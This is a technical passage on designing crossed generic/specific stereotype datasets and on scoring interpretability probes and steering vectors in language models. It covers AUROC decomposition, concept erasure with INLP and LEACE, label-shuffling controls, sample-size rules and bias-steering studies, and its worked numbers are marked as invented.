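A random split could put "Craguils are thieves" in the training set and "Those Craguils are thieves" in the test set, so a probe could succeed by recognising the trait. Wu and Wei prevent this by keeping related examples on the same side of the split. They group factual statements by relation, such as where someone was born, and keep each pair of harmful requests together.

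A crossed set needs three such units, because traits, groups and templates can all recur. Each trait, group and template should appear on only one side of the split. A set with 20 pairs of traits, 20 groups and 6 templates would have 19,200 sentences, since each combination uses the eight sentences of the core item.

| Part | Trait pairs | Groups | Templates | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 15 | 15 | 4 | 7,200 |
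| Test | 5 | 5 | 2 | 400 |
| Mixed | some from each side | some from each side | some from each side | 11,600 |

The mixed sentences can't go into the main training or test set, but they can help diagnose why a probe fails. For example, 2,400 of them combine new traits with familiar groups and templates. A probe that fails on these doesn't generalize well to new traits.

Close variants, such as "thieves" and "robbers" or "Scots" and "Scottish people", should be on the same side of the train/test split. The 400 test sentences provide less evidence than 400 independent examples would, because they all rest on five pairs of traits and five groups, and adding more templates would not change that.

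### Where the sentences can come from

Templates give the most control and suit the core item best, but they are repetitive and can sound stilted. A second test set based on natural sentences shows whether the results hold for ordinary writing. Sources include *GenericsKB* (2020), a collection of about 3.4 million sentences; *MGen*; and ConGen, the smaller collection by Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues.

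| Source | What it offers | Main drawback for a crossed set |
|---|---|---|
| *GenericsKB* | Fairly short natural generics, including many about plants and animals | Noisy, and its selected subset includes artificial sentences |
| *MGen* | 3.2 million generics and about 1 million quantified sentences, each with its source document | Long sentences that models may have seen in training |
| ConGen | 2,873 hand-labelled sentences with context | Small, and one person labelled most of it |
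| Templates | Control over every word | Repetitive and sometimes unnatural |
| Model-written text | Varied wording in any quantity | Form may change along with content |

About a quarter of the selected subset of *GenericsKB* comes from databases of facts instead of natural text. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues also found odd quantified sentences in the collection, such as "Some aardvarks dig holes", where "most" or "all" would fit better. *MGen* is more varied and fairly accurate. Annotators judged 87 per cent of a sample to be generic and roughly 5 per cent to be about particular things, and the rest were unclear. Its creators also released the candidates their classifier rejected. These include natural bare plurals that aren't generic, such as "Online master's programs close on May 5th and August 19th", but the builder will have to remove garbled sentences by hand.

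None of the three collections pairs its generics with matching specific sentences, so the builder has to write those. This creates a problem, because a model may have been trained on the original sentence but not the rewritten one. Replacing the group or the trait in every version reduces this difference in familiarity.

*SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024) is a source of stereotyped traits that people have already rated. It lists 25,861 combinations of a group and a trait, with how many annotators recognised each as a stereotype and how offensive they found it. *GeniL* (2024) contains over 50,000 sentences in nine languages, and native speakers marked whether each one promotes a generalisation or merely mentions it. Most sentences that combine a group with a stereotyped trait did not generalise. The ones that did not are good natural negatives because they contain the same key words as stereotypes.

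Language models can write varied pairs, but their output needs checking. Wu and Wei had Claude rewrite harmful requests in a natural style and write a harmless version of each. In one pair, a question about printing "twenty pound" notes became one about "stage money" notes. The median number of words changed was seven, and changing that many in a short sentence about a group could easily change its grammatical form too.

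Stepanova and colleagues asked two models for paraphrases and opposites of stereotypes, then filtered the results automatically. Paraphrases had to be close in meaning to the original without contradicting it, and opposites had to contradict it. Native speakers checked a sample that had passed the filters and accepted 91 to 98 per cent of the paraphrases and 94 to 98 per cent of the opposites. The filters worked poorly on idioms, such as "aren't the sharpest tools in the shed" in a paraphrase of "Blondes are dumb".

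### Limits of English templates

Many languages have no bare plural, so the core item can't be translated directly. Stepanova and colleagues' Spanish version of "Sleeping kids are cute" begins with "Los niños dormidos", which has a definite article and can also refer to particular children who are asleep. A Spanish translation of "Craguils are thieves" would have the same ambiguity, and only the context could make it clearly generic or specific. The Russian version of "Sleeping kids are cute" has no article, since Russian doesn't use them, and the Chinese version marks neither definiteness nor number.

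Word order and agreement also reduce the number of usable stereotypes. Stepanova and colleagues needed sentences that name the group first and then a trait whose wording doesn't depend on the group. They had to drop "Working women can't be good mothers", for example, because changing the group to men would mean changing "mothers" to "fathers". Of 304 stereotypes, they could use 194 in English, 186 in Russian, 166 in Spanish and 158 in Chinese. Their format doesn't suit languages that normally put the verb first, such as Arabic.

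The content of stereotypes doesn't transfer reliably between languages either. *SeeGULL Multilingual* contains 9,251 stereotypes about nationalities, of which only 949 also appear in an earlier English collection of about 7,000. A translated English list would therefore miss most of the stereotypes that annotators in other countries recognised.

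## Scoring a probe on the crossed pairs

A probe run on a crossed test set produces four groups of scores. Write SG for the mean score of stereotyped generics such as "Craguils are thieves", SS for stereotyped specifics ("Those Craguils are thieves"), HG for harmless generics ("Craguils are bakers") and HS for harmless specifics ("Those Craguils are bakers"). Three quantities summarise the means:

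content effect = (SG + SS)/2 − (HG + HS)/2

form effect = (SG + HG)/2 − (SS + HS)/2

interaction = (SG − SS) − (HG − HS)

The content effect is how much higher stereotyped sentences score than harmless ones, averaged over the two forms. The form effect is how much higher generics score than specifics, averaged over the two contents. The interaction is how much more the generic form adds to a stereotyped sentence than to a harmless one. The generic and specific sentences differ in both wording and scope, so "form" here covers both. Separating the two requires the extra levels of the design, such as "every Craguil" and "Craguils in this town".

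### Two invented probes

The numbers below are invented, and both probes give stereotyped generics the same mean score.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped generic (SG) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Stereotyped specific (SS) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Harmless generic (HG) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Harmless specific (HS) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Content effect** | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| **Form effect** | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| **Interaction** | 0 | 1.6 |

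For Probe A, the content effect is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and the form effect is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Making a sentence generic raises its score by 1.4 whatever the sentence is about, so the interaction is zero. For Probe B, the same change raises the score of an accusation of theft by 1.8 and that of a remark about baking by only 0.2.

To turn these gaps into AUROCs, assume that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If two group means are s apart, then

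AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 is there because the difference between two such scores has a variance of 2.

| Comparison | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped generics against harmless specifics | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Stereotyped against harmless, all generic | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Stereotyped against harmless, all specific | 0.66 | 0.56 |
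| Stereotyped generics against the other three groups | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The confounded contrast in the top row can't distinguish the probes. When form is matched, Probe A's score falls to 0.66, so most of its apparent performance came from form. Probe B responds to the combination of a stereotyped trait and a generalisation, as the conjunction definition requires. Under the content definition it would be a poor probe, because it barely responds to accusations against particular Craguils. Probe A is the better choice under the generalisation definition, since it separates generics from specifics with an AUROC of 0.84 for either content.

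Probe B's form effect of 1.0 is the average of 1.8 and 0.2, so it describes neither kind of sentence well. When the interaction is large, it is better to report the four means than the two main effects.

A linear probe's raw score, w·h + b, can show an interaction only if the activations contain one. Probe B is therefore possible only if the model represents stereotyped generalisations differently from the sum of their parts. Converting scores to probabilities with a logistic curve can create an interaction because the curve is nonlinear. Probe A would then show an interaction of −0.07 that comes entirely from the curve.

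### Averages that hide the result

A single AUROC for a whole dataset mixes comparisons within a form and across forms. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of what shared medical images reveal about patients, splits this AUROC exactly. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of pair, weighted by how often that kind occurs. Here is the split for Probe A on the earlier example dataset, in which 80 per cent of stereotypes and 20 per cent of neutral sentences are generic.

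| Stereotyped sentence | Harmless sentence | Share of pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Generic | 16% | 0.66 |
| Specific | Specific | 16% | 0.66 |
| Generic | Specific | 64% | 0.92 |
| Specific | Generic | 4% | 0.29 |

Probe A's weighted average is 0.81, mainly because form and content point the same way in 64 per cent of pairs. Probe B would get 0.84 on the same data, so the overall figures make two very different probes look alike. Balancing the dataset gives all four kinds of pair equal weight and lowers Probe A's figure to 0.63. The AUROC within each form is still easier to interpret, because it includes no comparisons across forms.

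Averaging over traits can hide just as much. Suppose a test set has five pairs of traits, with content effects of 1.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean is 0.6, as for Probe A, but one pair contributes half the total. Treating the five pairs as a sample of possible traits gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 1.29, so it isn't clear that the probe would respond to a new stereotype. An interval calculated from individual sentences would be misleadingly narrow. Groups and templates also need to be treated as samples, and Noël found that directions can vary with the surrounding prompt.

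### Training on one form and testing on another

The four means describe an existing probe. To test whether the model's activations contain information about stereotyping that doesn't depend on grammatical form, a builder can train a new probe on generics alone, with "Craguils are thieves" as a positive example and "Craguils are bakers" as a negative one. Because every training sentence has the same form, the probe can't use form to predict the label. The builder can then test it on specific sentences about new traits and groups.

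Suppose this probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on new generics. A score of 0.88 on specific sentences would mean that much the same direction separates stereotyped from harmless content in both forms. A score of 0.55 could have two causes, and training another probe on specific sentences would distinguish them. If that probe does well on new specific sentences, the information is present but lies in a different direction. If it does badly, a linear probe can't separate stereotyped from harmless content in specific sentences at that layer, at least with this much training data.

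The test should run in both directions and include sentences with "all", "most" and "some". The results should include how many sentences the probe flags at a fixed threshold, because AUROC does not change when every sentence's score shifts by the same amount. Probe A's AUROC is 0.66 on both generics and specifics. But at a threshold of 1.7, halfway between its two mean scores for generics, it would flag 62 per cent of the stereotyped generics and only 14 per cent of the stereotyped specifics.

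### Comparing the probe with a form-only baseline

In the dataset with the 80/20 split, form alone gives an AUROC of 0.80, and Probe A gets 0.81. He et al. prove that if activations carry no information about a label beyond what a yes-or-no tag provides, no score computed from them can have a higher AUROC than the tag alone. So a probe that clearly beats the baseline must be using something besides the tag, though a probe that only matches the baseline may still be using content.

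Subtracting 0.80 from 0.81 suggests that Probe A adds almost nothing to form. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why such subtractions mislead. They give the example of a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open. It would score below a baseline that uses the word alone, although it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. Their remedy is to train one probe on the baseline features and another on the baseline features together with the activations:

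added value = performance(form tags and activations) − performance(form tags alone)

Optimally combining the genericity tag with Probe A's score raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85, so the probe adds 0.05 rather than the 0.01 given by simple subtraction. Subtraction gives a lower figure because Probe A's score reflects the genericity tag imperfectly, which offsets some of the gain from the information it carries about content.

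The difference also mattered in real models. With simple subtraction, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available from the input words faded, while the rest lasted into deeper layers.

Added value still doesn't prove that a probe detects stereotypes, because it can come from anything the tags leave out, such as topic, plausibility or the harshness of individual words.

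### Retraining on balanced data

If a probe has a large form effect, the builder can retrain it on the training split of the crossed set and see whether the effect disappears. In the earlier example with perpendicular vectors, the difference of means on confounded data was c + g. On balanced data with content labels, the form vector g occurs equally often in both classes and cancels, leaving the content vector c. If the form effect remains after retraining, it needs a different explanation, such as an overlap between the content and form directions in the model.

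Under the conjunction definition, only stereotyped generics are positive, and the difference of means over the four groups is two thirds of c + g. This difference still includes the form effect, as it should, because generic form is part of the definition.

Hai and Li measured how much a confound lowers a probe's score in a similar way. They trained gender probes on data in which the gender label correlated with whether the sentence mentioned a profession or a character trait, and tested them on balanced data. The AUROC was 0.699 with no correlation and 0.615 with a correlation of 0.8. The results in between were noisy, and a correlation of 0.2 gave a higher score than no correlation, so the experiment supports little more than a general drop in score. The drop also did not appear when every test sentence contained a gendered word, because the scores were at the ceiling.

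### Removing the form direction

Another approach removes information about form from the activations instead of changing the training data. If the probe can still separate the sentences by content afterwards, it didn't need information about form. There are two standard methods.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The user trains a linear classifier to detect the unwanted property, removes the classifier's direction from every activation, and repeats both steps on what remains. One removal is rarely enough, because several directions can carry part of the same information.

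*LEACE* (2023) removes linear information about form in one step. It rests on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have the same mean activation. The method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the direction that correlates with form, and reverses the rescaling. Of the linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that make the means equal, this one changes the activations least. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers on the data used to fit the edit. After the edit, a linear classifier may still detect form in new sentences, and a nonlinear one may detect it even in the fitting data.

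The builder should therefore train a fresh classifier to detect form in new, edited sentences. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained probes on models that tracked brackets and similar patterns, deleted each probe's direction, and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. If a model stores the same fact in two places, deleting one copy disables the old probe, but a new probe can still read the other copy. Jiang also recommends deleting the same number of random directions as a comparison, since removing many directions can do damage regardless of what they encode.

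The bigger danger is removing content along with form. Suppose c and g are perpendicular and both have length 1. In the dataset with the 80/20 split, the average activation is 0.8c + g for generics and 0.2c for specifics. The difference, 0.6c + g, is the apparent form direction, but it is partly content. Deleting it leaves only the perpendicular direction, along which the four groups score as follows.

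| | Stereotyped | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.34 | −0.51 |
| Specific | 0.86 | 0.00 |

Generics and specifics now both average 0.17 over this dataset, so a linear classifier can't recover form from the dataset as a whole. But for the same content, generic form now lowers the score by 0.51, so "Craguils are thieves" scores below "Those Craguils are thieves". The content signal has also shrunk, from 1 to 0.86.

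He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. When two labels are associated, any edit that removes one of them both from the whole dataset and within each class of the other also destroys the linear signal for the other label. They found the effect in chest X-rays, where 88 per cent of images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. After they used LEACE to remove the tube label, an attempt to detect tubes did worse than guessing from the diagnosis, which seemed to show that the removal had worked. But tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their own variant of LEACE, which removes the property separately within each class, recovered most of the lost accuracy on the diagnosis.

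Another problem with INLP is that it relies on a classifier to find the unwanted property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that such a classifier can use correlated features even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. Deleting the classifier's direction then damages those other features, and enough repetitions can destroy the whole representation. In experiments on text, the damage grew with the correlation, until the main classifier was guessing at random. When the main classifier hadn't used the unwanted property before removal, some harm occurred at every level of correlation.

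Fitting the edit on the balanced crossed set avoids the mixture in the example above, and LEACE is the safer method. The builder should still check how much the edit changes the AUROC on specific sentences alone. Those sentences all share the same form, so a large drop would suggest that the edit has removed content. Under the conjunction definition, erasing form is the wrong test, because scope is part of what the probe should detect.

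### Why shuffled labels don't reveal a form confound

Papers on probes often include a control with random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the best-known version for parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

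| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was not meaningfully better at the real task, but it could memorise almost any set of tags. This is a good reason to prefer simple probes, but it doesn't show whether a probe uses form or content, because the random tags are unrelated to both.

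Shuffling the labels of whole sentences has the same limitation. In the confounded training set of stereotyped generics and harmless specifics, shuffling gives about half of each kind a positive label, which breaks the label's link to both content and form. A probe trained on the shuffled labels will therefore score about 0.5 on new sentences whether the original probe relied on theft, on bare plurals or on the word "that".

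Noël provides a real example. A word-counting classifier could sort the test set for evaluation awareness almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.515 after shuffling, so the control looked clean. The stereotype probes of Tumurchuluun and colleagues also passed this kind of control, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation of their accuracy but does not rule out the conflict between answer and story. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but this follows only if no other property correlates with the label.

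Shuffling labels can test for a confound if the shuffle preserves that confound. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the labels depended on where in a model's written reasoning an activation came from, so one control shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes at the layers studied beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

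The equivalent for stereotypes is to shuffle labels separately among generics and among specifics. In the 80/20 dataset, 80 per cent of the generics would still have the stereotype label, so a control probe could reach 0.80 by detecting form. A real probe therefore has to beat 0.80 instead of 0.5. If every stereotype is generic and every neutral sentence is specific, the shuffle changes no labels, so the control probe scores the same as the real one and no analysis of the dataset can separate form from content.

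### When a score near 0.5 means nothing

A form-matched AUROC near 0.5 may mean that the probe ignores content, or that the test was too small to tell. Hai and Li work out how to distinguish these cases for probes that detect gender, race, religion or age. When every sentence contained a demographic word, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of six models and four attributes. They explain this with the formula Φ(s/√2), where s is now the distance between the two classes in activation space, measured in standard deviations. The formula exceeds 0.997 once s reaches 4, and the measured distances ran from about 8 to 40. Models with a perfect AUROC can therefore differ greatly in s, which is the better measure for comparing them. Templates also inflate s, which fell by roughly half when a language model paraphrased the sentences.

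Scores drop when only a fraction α of the sentences contains a marker and the rest have random labels. Hai and Li prove what they call the purity law, which gives the highest AUROC that any probe can reach:

AUROC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

The terms cover pairs in which both sentences have a marker, only one does, or neither does. With α = 0.3 and a large s, the limit is 0.755. The measured values were lower, between 0.67 and 0.73, partly because the probes learn from limited data. The law would apply to stereotype data if the labels came from the author or forum of a post, since many posts by a prejudiced author contain no stereotype. It doesn't apply when annotators label each sentence, because a sentence without a stereotype is then labeled negative.

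Their sample-size rule is more widely useful. For equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, the test needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (3(AUROC − 0.5)²)

sentences in total. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, z₁ + z₂ is 2.49. Detecting Probe A's form-matched AUROC of 0.66 would take about 80 sentences. Detecting Probe B's 0.56 on specific sentences would take about 650, so the 200 specific sentences in the test set described earlier would probably miss it. With cross-validation, where each sentence takes its turn in the test set, Hai and Li's correction nearly doubles these numbers. The rule also assumes independent sentences, so a crossed set that reuses a few traits needs more. A null result from a smaller test should be reported as "underpowered", in their phrase, and not as "unbiased".

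These probes detect demographic markers, which Hai and Li say is not evidence of harm. One of their checks comes closer to testing for stereotyping. They applied the gender probes, trained only on sentences with gendered words, to sentences about 16 professions that contained no gendered words. The scores separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female professions with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. The sentences came from the same templates, so their generic form is unlikely to explain the separation, though 16 professions are a small sample.

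### From outcome to claim

Each claim in the table applies only to the model, layer, traits, groups and templates tested. Claims about what the model does with the information also need causal tests.

| Outcome | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| High AUROC on stereotyped generics against harmless specifics, with no other comparison | The probe separates these two sets of sentences |
| Real labels beat fully shuffled labels | Chance and memorisation don't explain the score |
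| Large form effect, with form-matched AUROC near 0.5 in a large enough test | The probe detects generic wording or scope |
| Content and form effects, no interaction (Probe A) | The probe responds to both, and its form-matched AUROC shows how well it detects content |
| Large content effect, little form effect or interaction | The probe separates stereotyped from harmless traits in both forms |
| High scores only for stereotyped generics (Probe B) | The probe detects stereotyped generalisations |
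| A probe trained on one form works on the others | Much the same direction separates the contents across forms |
| The original probe fails, but one retrained on balanced data succeeds | The activations contain the content, and the original training data were at fault |
| Content remains detectable after form has become undetectable to new linear classifiers | Detecting the content doesn't depend on linear information about form |
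| Form-matched AUROC near 0.5 in a test that is too small | None |

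## Testing what a steering vector changes

A probe that has learned genericity gives misleading scores, but a steering vector with the same fault changes what the model writes. To see how genericity gets into the vector, suppose again that stereotyped content adds a vector c to the activation and generic form adds a vector g. Let p₁ be the share of generics among the positive examples and p₀ the share among the negative ones. Leaving out whatever all the sentences have in common, the two averages are c + p₁g and p₀g, so the difference of means is

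v = c + (p₁ − p₀)g

When 80 per cent of the stereotypes and 20 per cent of the neutral sentences are generics, v = c + 0.6g. If the content direction c and the form direction g are at right angles and g is twice as long as c, v has a cosine of 0.64 with c and 0.77 with g. Steering with v then changes genericity more than stereotyping. The table gives the cosines for other imbalances under the same assumptions.

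| p₁ − p₀ | Cosine with content | Cosine with form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Peters and Ojea Quintana found a difference of roughly 0.1 between negative and other tweets, and a difference of that size does little damage. The last row shows the result of contrasting stereotypes that are all generic with neutral sentences that are all specific.

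A confounded vector also works badly as a debiasing tool. Suppose someone measures activations relative to the average harmless specific sentence, then deletes the part of each activation that lies along c + 0.6g. This removes 59 per cent of the genericity from "Tigers are striped" but only 41 per cent of the stereotyped content from "That Craguil is a thief".

Matched pairs make p₁ and p₀ equal, so g cancels. They don't cancel an interaction, meaning an extra vector i that appears only when a stereotyped trait occurs in a generic. With an interaction, the formula becomes

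v = c + (p₁ − p₀)g + p₁i

Pairs such as "Craguils are thieves" and "Craguils are bakers" give c + i, while a balanced crossed set gives c + i/2. The i term is part of the target under the conjunction definition but a nuisance under the content definition. Only pairs of specific sentences would remove it completely.

### Comparing the vector with a genericity vector

The easiest test is to build a second vector, a genericity vector, from harmless sentences by subtracting the average activation for "Those tigers are striped" and "Those bridges are heavy" from the average for "Tigers are striped" and "Bridges are heavy". A high cosine between this vector and the stereotype vector is a warning that the stereotype vector may partly encode generic form. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.2 is far from chance. The overlap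 could still come from one word, such as the missing "those", so researchers should repeat the comparison with genericity vectors made from other wordings.

A low cosine is less informative because similar directions don't reliably have similar effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour, such as thoroughness, changed 66 others in three models. Cosine similarity between the vectors explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in these side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23 per cent.

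One reason is that two behaviours can have opposite side effects on each other. In a Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction also had no positive correlation with how much the vector changed refusals.

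Ong and colleagues made a better forecast, also without steering the model. They used ordinary text to learn a linear map W that predicts activations a few layers after the point where the steering vector v is added. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour at that later layer. The forecast is the dot product of Wv and r. Its rank correlation with the measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. A builder could use the same method with a genericity probe trained on harmless sentences. But two halves of the measurements correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.91, so the forecast can't replace steering the model and reading what it writes.

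### Steering on birds and triangles

The most informative test is to apply the vector while the model answers questions about harmless subjects. A vector that removes only stereotypes should leave "Triangles have three sides" unchanged. If the model instead writes "Many triangles have three sides", the vector has weakened a harmless generalisation that has no exceptions.

Birds are a useful second subject, but the results are harder to interpret because "Most birds fly" is more precise than "Birds fly", so a hedge may be an improvement. The test also needs questions about particular things, because a vector could make the model cautious about everything. If the steered model writes that the Eiffel Tower may be in Paris, the vector is making it more cautious in general, and its hedging about triangles isn't good evidence that the vector represents genericity.

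Here are invented results for two vectors, given as the share of sentences in the model's answers that are generic.

| Subject of the answers | Unsteered | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Animals and shapes | 60% | 24% | 57% |

Both vectors cut generics about people by 25 percentage points, so a benchmark that counted prejudiced generalisations might rate them equally. But Vector A cuts generics by about 60 per cent whatever the subject, while Vector B hardly affects harmless generics about things other than people. Vector B's effect is more specific to people, but it could still remove harmless statements about them, such as "Italians eat pasta". The prompts about people should therefore cover both stereotyped and harmless traits.

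Three comparisons help to interpret such results. The genericity vector, built from sentences about tigers and bridges, shows the effect of changing only grammatical form. Random vectors of the same length show how much any disturbance changes the text. A stereotype vector rebuilt from balanced data shows whether the original vector's effects came from its training examples. If the original vector reduces generics about triangles and the balanced one doesn't, the likely cause is the confound with grammatical form in the original data. If both do, the model itself may link stereotyping with generalising.

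That last possibility is realistic, since steering commonly has side effects. In the study by Ong and colleagues, steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007.

Their procedure would suit this test well. For each vector, they found the range of strengths that left the text intact, then generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at five strengths within that range. They fitted a line to each prompt's scores and averaged the slopes. Testing several strengths matters because a vector may reduce stereotypes at a low strength and affect statements about triangles only at a higher one.

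Stereotype benchmarks are still necessary, since a vector that has no effect on statements about triangles may have no effect on stereotypes either. The benchmarks should include questions with a definite answer, because removing the direction in Li and colleagues' study improved scores partly by making the model choose no one. They should also include stories about individuals, because a vector that mostly represents genericity could stop the model from writing "Craguils are thieves" while the thief in every story was still a Craguil.

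### Counting generalisations in the output

Each of these tests needs a count of generalisations in free text. The audit in *Not What, But How* is a good starting point. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reads a response without seeing the question, gives a short reason, and labels it "Generalizing" or "Non-Generalizing". Its instructions are to use "Non-Generalizing" by default and to ignore statistical claims and words such as "some" and "many", but to count exaggerations such as "always".

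Two people checked the judge's labels on 150 responses. They accepted only 71 per cent of the "Generalizing" labels, but 98 to 100 per cent of the others. So the judge rarely misses a generalisation but often reports one that isn't there. If it labelled 15 per cent of responses "Generalizing", more than 4 of those 15 percentage points would be mistakes. The checkers could see the judge's labels, which may have made them more likely to agree.

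The audit needs two changes before it can measure the effect of a steering vector. One is to its instructions, which define a generalisation as a claim about a cultural group. A judge that followed them would ignore generalisations about birds and triangles. Replacing "cultural group" with "kind of person, animal or thing" would fix this.

The audit also labels each response as a whole, and a single generalisation makes the label positive. If each sentence has a 5 per cent chance of being a generalisation, a response of 5 sentences has a 23 per cent chance of a positive label, and a response of 15 sentences has a 54 per cent chance. A vector that only shortened answers would therefore seem to reduce generalising. Steering often changes length. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, largely a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation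 in side effects. Labelling each sentence separately and reporting the share that are generalisations avoids mistaking shorter answers for less generalising.

More detailed labels would also help. "Triangles have three sides", "All triangles have three sides" and "Many triangles have three sides" should each get a different label, so that the results show what replaced the missing generics. People should check a sample of the labels from both steered and unsteered text, without knowing which text was steered, because a judge's error rate may change when the text becomes odd.

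Finally, a test of the vector should compare the same model with and without steering. The three models in the audit generalised at different rates, with Ministral usually highest and Llama lowest, so a comparison across models could hide the vector's effect.

### What happened when topics were skewed

The experiment closest to testing a steering vector confounded with grammatical form used topic as the confound. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its answers. They sorted the examples into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One set kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90 per cent of its examples from a single topic.

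They first steered with the concept's average activation minus the average for all the concepts. They scored the answers from 0 to 2, combining how well the concept appears, whether the answer fits the question, and fluency. With skewed topics, the score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849, so it had become mostly a topic vector.

| Vector built from skewed data | Score |
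|---|---|
| No correction | 0.306 |
| Projection, without topic labels | 0.543 |
| Topic direction removed, using topic labels | 0.583 |

The projection keeps only directions along which the target concept's examples stand out more than those of other concepts. In full, for each class of examples, let S be the average of hhᵀ, where h is an activation measured from the average of all the class means. The method computes

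A = S(target) − r × the average S of the other classes

and keeps the few directions in which A is largest. The number r sets how heavily to penalise variation in the other classes. After projection, the vector's cosine with the topic direction was only 0.071, and the score was 88 per cent of what the same method achieved on balanced data.

This shows that a skewed training set can ruin a steering vector and that a correction can repair most of the damage. Whether the correction would work for genericity depends on the other classes. Consider an example with ten classes, where generics sit at 1 along a form direction, specific sentences sit at 0, and the target class consists entirely of generic stereotypes. If the other nine classes contain only specific sentences, then with r = 1 the value of A along the form direction is 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.80, so the method will tend to keep genericity. If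 the other classes are half generic, the value is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, and the method will tend to drop it.

The method thus needs harmless generics among its other classes, as a balanced dataset does, but it doesn't need a label for grammatical form. This is useful when the examples come from real text. In another experiment by Xenos and colleagues, adding 5 to 10 concepts provided most of the benefit.

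### What bias steering has achieved

Researchers have steered models to reduce several kinds of social bias, with uneven success. None of the studies below tested how steering affects harmless generics, and they varied in how closely they controlled the grammatical form of their examples.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, built gender vectors for eight models. They asked each model which gender a sentence indicated, and scored the sentence as the probability of a female answer minus that of a male answer. They subtracted the average activation of neutral sentences, then averaged the activations of 800 sentences on the female side and 800 on the male side, giving more weight to sentences with stronger scores. To steer a model, they removed the part of each activation along the resulting vector.

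Bias here is the root mean square of the scores, so it is zero if the model always considers both genders equally likely. Steering with the weighted difference of means lowered it from between 0.49 and 0.65 to between 0.02 and 0.37. An unweighted difference of means did worse in six of the eight models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the bias only from 0.65 to 0.60, while the weighted version lowered it to 0.32.

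This measure counts every inference about gender as bias. Only half of the dataset had its explicitly gendered terms replaced with neutral ones, so part of the improvement may come from the model failing to recognise gender that the sentence states. The sampling balanced the number of sentences about women and men, but not the share of generics in each group. There is no obvious reason for that share to differ, so genericity is probably a minor risk here.

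Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) controlled form much more tightly in *Shifting Perspectives*. Their pairs differed in one adjective. For example, an instruction to be "very accepting" or "very prejudiced" came before the same writing task. For each of nine categories in BBQ, they tried 50 combinations of instructions, adjectives, tasks and strengths, and kept the one with the highest accuracy. Accuracy rose by an average of 12.2 percentage points for a Mistral model, 4.7 for Llama and 3.2 for Qwen.

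Choosing the best of 50 attempts by its BBQ accuracy probably inflates these gains. But accuracy also improved on two categories that weren't used for tuning, which combined race with gender or with social class. On these, the average of the nine vectors raised Mistral's accuracy by 9.5 and 12.6 points, Llama's by 7.3 and 3.6, and Qwen's by 2.7 and 1.0. On a test of general knowledge, the averaged vector lowered Mistral's accuracy from 50.3 to 46.6 per cent but raised Llama's from 52.9 to 58.1.

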